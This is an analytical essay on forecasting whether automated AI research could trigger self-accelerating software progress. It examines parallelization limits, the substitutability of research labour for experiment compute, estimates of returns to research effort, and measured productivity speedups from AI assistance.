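The assumption that speed suffers no penalty is probably too generous, because a researcher who thinks 30 times as fast still has to wait for experiments. If a tenth of the original working time is waiting that nobody can shorten, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of only 7.7, before allowing for limited compute. Forethought's weight of 0.5 on labour roughly accounts for scarce chips, but it sets no upper limit on the speedup.

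### Whether AI researchers would lose less

All these values of λ come from human research or from guesses, and AI researchers could coordinate much better than people. Trammell notes that new copies can start with the same weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and the same information about the project. They can share code and experiment logs without years of training. He expects switching from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together. He also suggests in the interview that a company could build larger, integrated minds instead of adding more separate ones. If so, a constant λ based on human teams would be too pessimistic.

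Copies of an AI system are easy to coordinate because they are similar, but that similarity could also make them less useful. Trammell argues that today's AI systems are much less diverse in their thinking than a human team of the same size, because copies share biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Better coordination can't fully compensate for this. In the earlier example with 100 promising ideas, a shared task list would let 100 copies test all 100 ideas instead of 63. But if the model could only think of 40 of them, every copy after the fortieth would add nothing. Developers might get around the problem by training copies differently, though the copies would then lose some of the advantage of starting out identical. Trammell expects AI teams to eventually become more diverse than human ones.

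The AI Futures Model applies the same penalty to human and AI coders, although one of its makers agreed that separate penalties would be better. I think so too, but a modeller would then have to estimate two unknown exponents instead of one.

### A ceiling on instant progress

Trammell mainly objects to the form of the standard equation, which implies that enough researchers could achieve any speed of progress as long as λ is above 0. With λ = 0.5, for example, a team 2.8 billion times as large would do a year's research in ten minutes. A lower λ only raises the number of researchers needed. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers using today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

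He therefore adds another input, parallelization technology, which covers the tools and methods that let researchers divide up work and combine the results. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is one example. Whichever is scarcer, research input or parallelization technology, limits progress. With P for the amount of research input that current technology can use at once, a simple version of the idea is:

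dA/dt = A^(1-β) · [min(F, P)]^λ

Adding researchers speeds up progress until F reaches P, and then has no effect until P rises. In a smoother version, the benefit would fade gradually as F approaches and passes P.

Progress after full automation then depends on how quickly P grows. If P grows as fast as research input, the standard result holds. If P grows somewhat more slowly, progress can still accelerate, but less sharply. If P grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

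Suppose research input rises in proportion to A, while P rises in proportion to A^q, with q below 1. Once P becomes the limit, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(qλ-β), so progress accelerates only if q · r is above 1. An r above 1 is therefore still necessary for acceleration, but no longer sufficient. With r = 2, for example, q must exceed one half.

Past data provide little evidence about q because, Trammell thinks, parallelization technology has historically improved fast enough that progress was limited more by a shortage of researchers than by the difficulty of working in parallel. He doesn't conclude that this difficulty will prevent or even delay an acceleration, and he still considers the standard equation useful when modellers don't extrapolate too far from past experience.

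He proposes measuring the limit directly by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient, for a fixed period. Researchers could see at what group size the agents start to duplicate work or get in one another's way, and whether better coordination software changes that size. Another approach is to study past improvements to a program that trains such a model. If the improvements work independently, different people could have found them at the same time, but if each depends on earlier ones, they probably had to come in sequence.

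An experiment of this kind would have to control compute carefully. If the agents share a fixed number of chips, progress may level off because they run out of compute, even if they coordinate perfectly. If each agent has its own chips, the experiment measures the returns to adding labour and compute together. That is closer to λ in the standard equation, but less like the situation of a company whose supply of AI researchers grows faster than its supply of chips.

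## Whether research labour can replace experiment compute

Once AI does the research, a company could have a thousand times as much research labour while its stock of chips stays the same. Each researcher would then have a thousandth as much compute for experiments. How much the extra labour achieves depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiment compute.

### The ceiling on research input

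Modellers usually combine the two inputs with a constant-elasticity formula:

F = (a·K^ρ + (1-a)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

F is research input, K is experiment compute, L is research labour, and ρ = (σ-1)/σ. Here a is the weight on compute, whereas in METR's equation it was the weight on labour. If K and L are measured relative to their present amounts, K, L and F all equal 1 today.

The elasticity σ describes how a company changes its ratio of compute to researchers when their relative price changes. If the price of compute halves relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs will use 2^σ times as much compute per researcher. With σ = 0, the ratio stays the same. With σ = 1, it doubles, so compute's share of the budget stays the same. With σ = 2, it quadruples, so compute's share rises.

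To find the effect of unlimited labour, keep K at 1 and let L grow. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero and the labour term disappears:

F → a^(1/ρ)

No amount of labour can raise research input above this ceiling, although more compute raises the ceiling in proportion.

The ceiling depends on *a* as well as σ. For a company that minimises its costs, *a* equals compute's current share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which suggests a compute share of two thirds. Tom Davidson assumes one half in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

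| σ | ρ | Ceiling if a = 1/2 | Ceiling if a = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | -2.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.45 | -1.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 0.7 | -0.43 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| 0.87 | -0.15 | about 100 | 15 |
| 1 | 0 | none | none |

With a compute share of two thirds and σ at 0.45, ten times as much labour multiplies research input by 1.36, which is almost the maximum. With σ at 0.87, research input approaches its maximum much more slowly. Ten times as much labour doubles research input, a thousand times as much multiplies it by 5, and a million times as much multiplies it by 10.

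These figures are for research input. Models that then apply the parallelization exponent λ have a lower limit on the speed of progress. With λ = 0.6, for example, a ceiling of 15 on research input becomes a maximum speedup of about 5.

Some models leave out this bottleneck. Tadepalli studies only when AI labour can replace human labour and leaves experiment compute to future research, so no limit on experiment compute applied in the 49% of draws that ended in self-sustaining acceleration.

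### Values borrowed from factories

Economists have estimated σ thousands of times for labour and capital (machines, buildings and equipment). They often do this by measuring how much more capital per worker firms use when wages rise relative to the cost of capital.

The range most often cited in the debate about AI comes from *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*. Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020) pooled 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and put the long-run elasticity for the whole economy between 0.45 and 0.87. Most estimates for single industries were close to the economy-wide estimate.

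The true value may be lower still. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, which averaged 0.9. They found that imprecise studies tended to report larger values, which suggests that researchers publish large estimates more readily than small ones. Correcting for this publication bias lowered the average to 0.5. It fell to 0.3, with an upper 95% bound of 0.6, when they also gave more weight to better methods, such as comparing industries instead of countries. They acknowledge that the choice of best methods is subjective.

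Knoblach and colleagues attribute most of the variation in estimates of σ to how each study models technological change, while Gechert and colleagues found that this had little systematic effect on the estimates. But both meta-analyses reject a σ of 1, the value economists most often assume for convenience.

Epoch AI took a σ of 0.7, which Oberfield and Raval (2014) had estimated for American manufacturing, and used it to argue that a software-driven acceleration in AI progress would end before efficiency had risen tenfold. In Davidson's reconstruction of this argument, which uses a rounded ρ of -0.4 and equal weights, software progress could never be more than about 6 times as fast as today, and diminishing returns would slow it from there.

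Factory capital is a poor stand-in for experiment compute. A factory's machines perform the same operations on every product, so workers without machines add little. But researchers who are short of chips can run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early or think longer about which to run. Factory studies also cover too small a range. Davidson notes that the ratio of labour to capital typically varies only about twofold in these studies, whereas simulations of AI progress can multiply labour by thousands. Finally, factories have mostly replaced workers with machines, while an AI company would be replacing machine time with labour, which the formula assumes is just as easy.

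On the other hand, some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, and researchers may be able to find this out only by running the large experiment. In such cases, compute is at least as hard to replace with labour as factory machines are. The factory estimates can't determine σ for AI research, but they are a good reason not to treat σ = 1 as a neutral default.

### Estimates from four AI companies

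Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of σ from data on AI companies. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 11 of them from DeepMind. Using the same basic method as for factories, they compared the logarithm of each company's compute per employee with the logarithm of the price of labour relative to compute, and took the slope as σ.

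They calculated it in two ways:

| Measure of the compute input | Estimate of σ | Standard error, allowing for poor data |
|---|---|---|
| Total research compute | 2.58 | 0.66 |
| Number of experiments near the size of the largest models | -0.10 | 0.42 |

The theory does not allow a negative σ, but the second estimate, -0.10, is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the first estimate is right, labour can easily replace compute, so compute does not cap progress. If the second is right, additional labour is useless without additional experiments. Each estimate is more than two standard errors from 1, so either one alone would appear to settle whether labour can replace compute.

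The two estimates of σ conflict because the price of a unit of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Suppose compute becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages, and a company responds by using 380 times as much per researcher. That implies a σ of 2.58. But suppose the company's largest model has also become 380 times as big. Each researcher can then run the same number of full-size experiments as before, although each one costs 38 times as much relative to wages. If the company runs just as many per researcher despite the higher price, σ is zero.

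Whitfill and Wu think the data are better for the first version, which uses total compute, but they see a sign that it is wrong. If total compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed enormously.

The data are weak for both versions. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. The worst problem is that Whitfill and Wu could not observe research compute. They assumed that it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a single news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%.

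An error in the one-third figure would not change σ if the true ratio had stayed constant, but a changing ratio could distort both estimates, especially the second. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so it cancels out and leaves only the relationship between headcount and prices, which is very indirect evidence about experiments.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different data and methods. Using only data from 2020 onwards reduced the first estimate to 1.49, with a standard error of about 0.65. Calculating compute prices differently reduced it to 0.89. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, although it is below the threshold of 1. The second estimate stayed near or below zero throughout.

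Cunningham and colleagues now call the findings inconclusive. They write that a company would ideally give its research teams random amounts of labour and compute, but that this would be expensive. Using AI labour in the experiment would cost less. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Such a survey would need very precise answers. With a compute share of two thirds, doubling the number of researchers raises research input by 19% if σ is 0.45 and by 25% if σ is 0.87. Few managers could tell these gains apart, yet the most that adding researchers alone could multiply research input is 1.4 times in the first case and 15 times in the second. Evidence from current speedups has the same problem. METR (2026) points out that Anthropic's overall research speedup can be smaller than its researcher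 uplift because research also needs compute, but such a gap would appear at any value of σ.

### Reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck

Davidson accepts that compute could limit an acceleration, but expects this to happen late. He thinks ρ for AI research is most likely between -0.2 and 0, which corresponds to a σ between 0.83 and 1.

A company that suddenly has more workers than machines may be unable to use the extra workers at first, but over time it can invent methods that suit its new mix of inputs. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. However, the range of 0.45 to 0.87 is already a long-run estimate, so it should include much of this adaptation. The AI researchers might also need experiments to discover which new methods work.

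Another reason is that studies of factories measure the effect of more workers, while AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Davidson expects smarter workers to be less constrained by compute, which is plausible because a better researcher learns more from each experiment. But if a modeller counts intelligence as more labour, the ceiling does not change. The modeller has to represent intelligence differently, for example as a multiplier on the value of every experiment.

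Davidson also argues that AI can improve by several routes, and that compute would have to block all of them to stop progress. Researchers might learn from small experiments, build better tools around existing models or use AI to generate training data. But the routes that need little compute may also run out sooner. A company that switches to them could avoid the compute ceiling and still slow down because r, the returns to research effort, is lower for those routes.

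His most important argument for the value of ρ is that a low ceiling on the speedup is implausible. He has discussed with AI researchers what a company could do with abundant labour, such as optimising every part of its software and designing much better experiments. He concludes that a maximum speedup below 10 is implausible and one below 30 seems rather unlikely. With equal weights, a ceiling of about 30 corresponds to a ρ of -0.2.

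Davidson infers ρ from a judgment about the maximum speed, so the estimate is no better supported than that judgment. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low maximum speed. The inferred ρ also depends on compute's share. If that share is two thirds, a ρ of -0.2 gives a ceiling of only 7.6, and a ceiling of 30 requires a ρ of about -0.12. A modeller who copies Davidson's range for ρ but uses a different compute share would contradict the judgment behind that range.

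### Whether better software makes experiments cheaper

All the ceilings so far assume that the supply of experiments stays constant. Davidson objects that better software lets a company run more experiments on the same chips.

The condition for self-sustaining acceleration changes if software progress increases the supply of AI labour and the supply of experiments equally. Doubling both inputs doubles F at any value of σ, so compute no longer caps research input, which rises in proportion to software efficiency A. Progress then accelerates whenever r is above 1.

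Experiments might benefit less than labour does from increases in A. If the supply of experiments rises in proportion to A^s, with s below 1, experiments eventually become the scarcer input. If σ is also below 1, acceleration requires s · r to be above 1. This condition has the same form as the one for Trammell's parallelization technology.

The usual reply is that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. Whitfill and Wu observe that better software does not increase the number of such experiments, because it raises the effective compute of the experiments and of the largest model by the same factor. If researchers do need such experiments, s is zero.

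Davidson answers that researchers might learn to extrapolate from smaller and smaller experiments. He also argues that if near-frontier experiments were essential, progress should already have slowed. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, but algorithmic progress has not obviously slowed.

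The historical argument is strong evidence against a σ of zero, at which fewer experiments would have meant less research input no matter how many people AI companies hired. It is weaker evidence against a σ of 0.7, because AI companies hired very quickly over the same period, and at that value the extra researchers could have made up for a moderate fall in experiments. Companies may also have been able to run more experiments than the worldwide figures suggest, since the leading ones greatly increased their share of AI spending.

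Whether research labour can replace experiment compute depends mainly on how well small experiments predict the behaviour of large models. If they predict it well, σ matters much less than the economic studies imply. To test the predictions, researchers could check how often improvements found at one scale still work at scales 10, 100 and 1,000 times larger, which would be easier than measuring σ.

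### How much the choice of ρ changes a simulation

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses a median ρ of about -0.15, based on guesses about hypothetical laboratories, such as one with a tenth of the compute. This is equivalent to a σ of 0.87, at the top of the range estimated from factories. Kwa chose a ρ of 0 for METR's simpler model. The two values of ρ are close, but only the negative one implies a ceiling on how much extra labour can speed up research when compute is fixed.

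Kwa asked Eli Lifland, one of the AI Futures modellers, why they had not used a ρ of 0 as well. Lifland objected that with ρ at 0, a fixed number of researchers with infinite compute would make infinitely fast progress, which seemed implausible. Kwa finds this less implausible, because researchers with infinite compute might build superintelligent AI within days or weeks, and that AI could then develop algorithms that would otherwise take billions of years.

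Kwa's more practical reason is that the choice hardly affects the period that his model covers. The ratio of effective labour to compute changes by a factor of only 10 to 100 before AI automates nearly all research. The formula shows what this means for research input, with equal weights and constant compute:

| Increase in labour | ρ = 0 | ρ = -0.15 | ρ = -0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
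| 100-fold | 10 | 6.8 | 3.9 |
| 1,000-fold | 32 | 13 | 4.9 |
| 100,000-fold | 316 | 34 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | unlimited | about 100 | 5.7 |

If labour grows 10-fold while compute stays fixed, the difference between a ρ of 0 and a ρ of -0.15 is far smaller than the uncertainty about other parameters. If labour grows 100-fold, the difference is noticeable, but Kwa reduces it by giving labour a smaller weight. With a labour weight of one quarter, research input would rise 3.2-fold at a ρ of 0 and 2.4-fold at -0.15. In runs that reach 99% automation around 2034, labour and compute grow at about the same rate, so ρ makes almost no difference. It matters most in the fastest runs, where Kwa's choice of 0 makes progress faster.

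Kwa's argument doesn't justify a ρ of -0.4, which would reduce research input substantially even within his range, and it doesn't cover the period after full automation. Davidson similarly says that values between -0.2 and 0 give similar results early in an acceleration, when labour has risen 10-fold to 1,000-fold. With 1,000 times the labour, however, research input would be 32 at a ρ of 0 and only 10 at -0.2.

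The AI Futures Model does simulate the later period, but its ceiling applies only to the rate of experiments, not to research taste. An error in ρ therefore distorts its results less than it would in a model that puts all research labour into the formula, provided that better taste can keep increasing what researchers learn from each experiment.

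## Returns to research estimated from AI's own record

The most direct way to estimate r, the returns to research effort, is to compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast AI research has grown. This avoids having to decide which other field resembles AI, but the estimates still range from about 0.3 to 4. Most of the disagreement comes from how modellers treat compute and count improvements in capability.

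### Why steady growth reveals only a ratio

Let g_A be the growth rate of software efficiency and g_F the growth rate of research input. Both are in natural logarithms, so 0.69 a year is a doubling and 1.1 is a tripling. Dividing the idea production function by A gives:

g_A = A^(-β) · F^λ

Taking logarithms and differentiating shows how the pace of progress itself changes:

growth rate of g_A = λ · g_F - β · g_A

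If software efficiency and research input both grow at constant rates, the left-hand side is zero, and so:

r = λ/β = g_A / g_F

If efficiency triples every year while research input doubles, r is about 1.6.

λ and β cannot be estimated separately from steady growth. A field with λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5 would have the same history as one with λ = 0.16 and β = 0.1. But if both suddenly had 100 times as much research input, the first would progress 40 times as fast and the second only twice as fast.

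To estimate the two exponents, λ and β, separately, a modeller needs data from a period when research effort sped up or slowed down. Erdil and colleagues show that the data rarely allow this. In the US economy, research effort and productivity rose so closely together (a correlation of 0.974) that 67 years of data are worth only about 3 independent observations for this purpose. The data for computer chess are better because the amount of testing fluctuated. They give estimates of 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β, with standard errors below 0.1.

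Forethought works around the problem by drawing r and the exponent on labour, λ, independently and calculating β from them. A draw with a high λ then also has a high β, which keeps their ratio consistent with the evidence.

### The first estimates, from chess to computer vision

Erdil and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to estimate r for software. They studied two AI fields, computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), alongside the three other kinds of software already discussed:

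| Field | Estimate of r | 90% interval | Growth of output divided by growth of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| Logic solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

The chess result shows that estimating r by dividing one growth rate by another can be unreliable. The chess program's efficiency grew 55% a year and the number of tests grew 23%, so division gives an r of 2.4. Fitting the full equation to 255 data points gives about a third of that. Progress was far from steady, with a sudden jump in 2020 when the developers added a neural network.

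The AI fields have no such detailed record. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress (training efficiency doubled every 9 months between 2012 and 2022) and a count of the people who published relevant papers. They updated a very broad prior for r, with a 90% range from 0.03 to 37.5, on that single observation. They chose the prior to make steady growth the typical outcome, which helps explain why the medians for both AI fields are almost identical to the results of simple division. If division is as misleading for computer vision as it is for chess, the true r would be about 0.5, and they could not have detected the error from one data point.

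There are other reasons to doubt these estimates. The median λ for computer vision is 1.41, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Cause and effect may also run in both directions, since people move into fields that look promising. Erdil and colleagues could not correct for this or say whether it makes their chess estimate too high or too low.

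The output measures also differ from the one that the threshold at r = 1 requires, which is how many AI researchers a company can run on its chips. The computer vision data measure the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement learning data measure how much practice a system needs. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* acknowledges that neither is an exact match.

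### Adding language models

In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill applied the same method to language models, using the number of published papers as research input. Tadepalli lists their estimate for language models as 1.89 (interval 1.07 to 3.21) and their new estimate for computer vision as 1.26 (interval 0.73 to 2.09).

These figures have reached the policy debate. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 across the three AI fields. They calculate that if r stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else slowed AI progress, it would become ten times as fast within about 1.5 years. They discuss limited compute separately and call the evidence mixed. However, Ho and Whitfill show that a standard adjustment for limited compute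 would bring all their central estimates below 1.

### The laboratory calculation

Ho and Whitfill doubted that paper counts were a good measure of research, so they also estimated r from the growth of one company, OpenAI, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They used four numbers:

| Quantity | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of compute | 1.3 | 3.7-fold a year |
| Growth of staff | 0.85 | 2.3-fold a year |
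| Compute's weight in research input | 0.67 | two thirds of research spending |
| Growth of software efficiency | 1.1 | 3-fold a year |

The calculation then takes three steps:

1. Research input grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15 a year.
2. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96.
3. After full automation, better software increases research labour but leaves compute unchanged. Labour has a weight of one third, so the value to compare with the threshold is 0.96 × 1/3, or about 0.32.

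An adjusted r of 0.32 is far too low for progress to accelerate. Each doubling of software efficiency would only double the number of AI researchers, but it would take almost nine times as much cumulative research labour as the doubling before it. The same adjustment reduces the paper-based estimate of r for language models from 1.89 to 0.63.

The third step uses the condition that Whitfill and Wu derived for a σ of 1. With a lower σ, acceleration would be even less likely.

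The weight on compute is uncertain, but the uncertainty doesn't change the conclusion. OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which gives a weight of 0.59. Counting only research staff, adding their equity, and defining research spending more broadly raises the weight to about 0.75. Across that range, the adjusted r falls from 0.40 to 0.23. With the central weight, software efficiency would have to grow more than 30-fold a year to reach the threshold, and even the highest published estimates are around tenfold.

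The choice of which experiments to count matters much more. If only experiments near the size of the largest models produce useful results, and the number a company can run has not grown, then staff growth must account for all the progress. The adjusted r is then 1.1 / 0.85, or about 1.3. The same data about OpenAI therefore support either conclusion, depending on whether the relevant compute grew 3.7-fold a year or not at all.

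The higher r from this assumption is weaker support for acceleration than it looks. When Whitfill and Wu counted only near-frontier experiments, they estimated a σ close to zero, which would stop an acceleration however high r was. A modeller who combines the higher r with a σ of 1 should explain why.

Better software might also reduce the compute each experiment needs, as Davidson argues. If the supply of experiments rose in full proportion to software efficiency, the third step would be unnecessary and r would stay at 0.96. If experiments benefited half as much as labour, the adjusted r would be 0.64.

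### Forethought's route to a higher value

Forethought arrives at a median of 1.2, also for a company with constant compute. It starts with the estimate for computer vision and makes five adjustments, mostly by judgment:

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Computer vision estimate | 1.4 |
| Up, because more efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Up, for improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
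| Down, because compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Down, because researchers can no longer exploit ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Down, because returns will worsen before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

The first adjustment raises r the most. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a more capable model with the same chips. Forethought assumes that this improvement is as useful as doubling the number of AI researchers twice. Small machine-learning experiments suggested 1.7 doublings and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, so Forethought settled on 2. The final r would be about 1.0 with the lower figure, 1.5 with the higher one, and 0.6 with no allowance for better capabilities.

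Ho and Whitfill accept that the usual models neglect intelligence, but they are unsure whether correcting this would raise or lower r. Smarter researchers may contribute far more than additional ones, which would raise r. But intelligence has probably grown much more slowly than effective compute, so using it to measure progress would lower r.

The second adjustment covers techniques such as fine-tuning, better prompts and software that lets a model use tools. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) cites an analysis in which a single technique of this kind often improved performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, though only in particular domains. The 45% increase is Forethought's guess at how much these techniques add overall.

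Forethought's reduction of r from 4 to 3 for constant compute looks too small. Its model gives labour and compute equal weight, so if compute had grown 1.5 times as fast as the number of researchers, as at OpenAI, holding compute constant would reduce r by 60% instead of 25%. The final median would then be about 0.6. This correction is rough because the computer vision data come from an earlier period. Forethought defends its smaller reduction partly by arguing that the most important experiments are near-frontier ones, whose number has not risen. The same assumption raises the laboratory calculation to 1.3.

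As a check, Forethought estimated r from efficiency gains alone, leaving out improvements in capabilities. It got a value between 1 and 2 and concluded that r was still fairly likely to exceed 1. But this estimate doesn't include the three downward adjustments in the table. Applying them in the same proportions lowers it to between 0.3 and 0.6, close to Ho and Whitfill's result.

Multiplying Ho and Whitfill's laboratory estimate of 0.32 by Forethought's two upward adjustments gives 0.9, and applying the last two downward adjustments as well gives less than 0.4. Forethought's median of 1.2 therefore depends on both a generous allowance for capabilities and a small penalty for constant compute. Its range of 0.4 to 3.6 includes most of the alternative estimates, but not the laboratory estimate.

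### Errors in measuring research effort

AI companies use ideas developed elsewhere. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, a way of linking the layers of a neural network that came from computer vision and is now common in language models. Both of their methods miss such spillovers. One counts language papers, which leaves out work on vision, and the other uses OpenAI's staff and compute, which leaves out academic research.

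Including academia would probably raise r, because its staff and compute have grown more slowly than OpenAI's. If half of the relevant research took place in universities and grew 0.3 a year, total research input would have grown 0.73 a year instead of 1.15, and r would be 1.5 instead of 0.96. The adjusted value would be about 0.5. A company would benefit from the higher r only if its AI researchers could also do the work that academics used to do. Ho and Whitfill note, however, that outside ideas may be much less useful because nobody has shown that they work at the scale of the largest models, in which case the estimate without academia is closer to the truth.

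Forethought's estimate has the same weakness because it starts from a count of people who published on computer vision and deep learning. The count leaves out work on chips, programming tools and other branches of AI.

Paper counts partly reflect researchers' productivity, because better researchers tend to publish more, but they do not measure the work of training models. With software efficiency growing 1.1 a year, an r of 1.89 implies that research effort grew only about 0.58 a year, half as fast as OpenAI's combined staff and compute. If companies do a growing share of the important work and publish little of it, paper counts understate the growth of effort and lead to an estimate of r that is too high.

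Staff counts are also becoming a less reliable measure of research effort, because they leave out the part of the research that AI now does. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. If research effort grew faster than staff numbers during that period, estimates based on headcounts will overstate r, and the error will increase as automation continues.

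### Errors in measuring progress

Software efficiency is no easier to measure than effort. Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval from 5 to 14 months. Using the ends of that interval in the laboratory calculation gives r between 0.5 and 1.4, or between 0.17 and 0.48 after the adjustment for constant compute.

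Erdil and colleagues point out that efficiency gains differ greatly between tasks, which a single number can't show. The compute needed for an easy benchmark may fall sharply while the compute needed for a broader one falls little. New algorithms can also save more compute in large systems than in small ones, so the measured rate depends on the system's size.

Ho and Whitfill assumed that software progress had been steady, and they consider the evidence for this quite weak. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped it up. The equation for the growth of g_A shows how much this matters. If the pace of progress is itself rising at a rate x, then:

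r = (g_A + x/β) / g_F

If x is 0.1, so that progress gets about 10% faster each year, and β is 0.25, the laboratory r rises from 0.96 to 1.3. The adjusted r would still be about 0.43 after this correction. The correction also requires a value for β, which the growth data do not provide.

Measured progress may also depend on continued growth in hardware. Forethought adjusted for this using two studies of image recognition. OpenAI measured the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Epoch AI allowed for improvement at larger scales and found that efficiency doubled every 9 months. Forethought therefore multiplied r by 9/16.

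This ratio is a weak basis for the adjustment because the studies also differ in their methods and years. But Ho and Whitfill make no such reduction, and applying it to their laboratory calculation would lower the adjusted r from 0.32 to 0.18, so scale is a reason to distrust high estimates from either source.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The newest estimates measure the compute needed to run AI instead of the compute needed to train it, which is closer to what the threshold requires. Tadepalli uses a 2025 estimate by Gundlach and colleagues of how quickly AI has come to need less compute for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. They inferred this rate from the prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download, after removing the effect of better hardware. Efficiency grew 3.2-fold a year, or 1.17 in natural log units.

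That estimate covers few models and a short period, so Tadepalli combined it with three estimates of training efficiency. The combined rate is 0.92 a year, or 2.5-fold, with a range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. Dividing this rate by the annual growth rate of laboratory staff, 0.86, gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

This estimate is close to Ho and Whitfill's 0.96, but the two aren't directly comparable because Tadepalli leaves experiment compute out of research input. Putting the new efficiency rate into Ho and Whitfill's formula gives an r of 0.8, or 0.27 with constant compute.

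Tadepalli also handles capability differently from Forethought, which converts it into an equivalent number of researchers. In Tadepalli's model, no number of copies of an AI can do a task that is too hard for it. Acceleration therefore also requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. Tadepalli estimates the speed of this takeover from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to software. Each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work, judging by the lengths of METR's 96 tasks.

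The second r is estimated at 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and it also has to exceed 1. It measures how many times the limit on research from human-only tasks doubles each time research input doubles. In 80% of Tadepalli's simulation draws, the r for efficiency is the lower of the two. If this is right, rapid gains in capability cannot make up for slow gains in efficiency, and Forethought's doubling of r for better capabilities would be hard to justify. But the 60% figure assumes that AI research has the same mix of short and long tasks as METR's test, and nobody has published the data needed to check that.

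More years of the same data would do little to settle r, because the main disputes are about what to count as research input. Chan and colleagues want AI companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Those reports would replace the rough compute weight in the laboratory calculation with a measured one and show how much AI labour the headcounts leave out. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to measure how much software progress comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. If most of it comes from data, they would consider a software-driven acceleration less likely, although AI might also learn to produce better data.

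## Measured speedups from AI assistance

People can try to measure directly how much AI speeds up researchers today, which they cannot do for the returns to research. In early 2025, modellers had little more than guesses. By November 2026, they could use randomized trials, surveys, counts of code and an outside assessment of Anthropic. The results range from a 19% slowdown to a 12-fold speedup, partly because they are estimates of three different quantities.

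A speedup from AI assistance can refer to time per task (how long a task takes with AI relative to without it), researcher uplift or the progress multiplier. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Mythos is an Anthropic model), an uplift of 4 means that Anthropic with AI is as well off as it would be without AI if each employee did four hours of work in every hour.

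A large cut in time per task can speed up overall progress only slightly. Suppose AI halves the time coding takes, and coding is half of a researcher's working time. The researcher then finishes the same work in 75% of the time, which is an uplift of 1.33. If labour and experiment compute have equal weight, software progress speeds up by a factor of about 1.15, the square root of 1.33. If half of AI progress comes from growth in training compute, and that growth stays the same, overall progress speeds up by only about 8%.

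### The 2025 trial

METR ran its first trial between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on their own projects for $150 an hour. The developers described each task before starting it, and METR then randomly assigned it to be done with or without AI (METR, 2026). Random assignment should have made the two groups of tasks equally hard on average, so a difference in the time they took would show the effect of AI.

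Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. According to Kwa, the developers estimated that AI sped them up by about 20%, so they were wrong by roughly 40 percentage points. A modeller who relied on their estimate would have got even the direction of the effect wrong.

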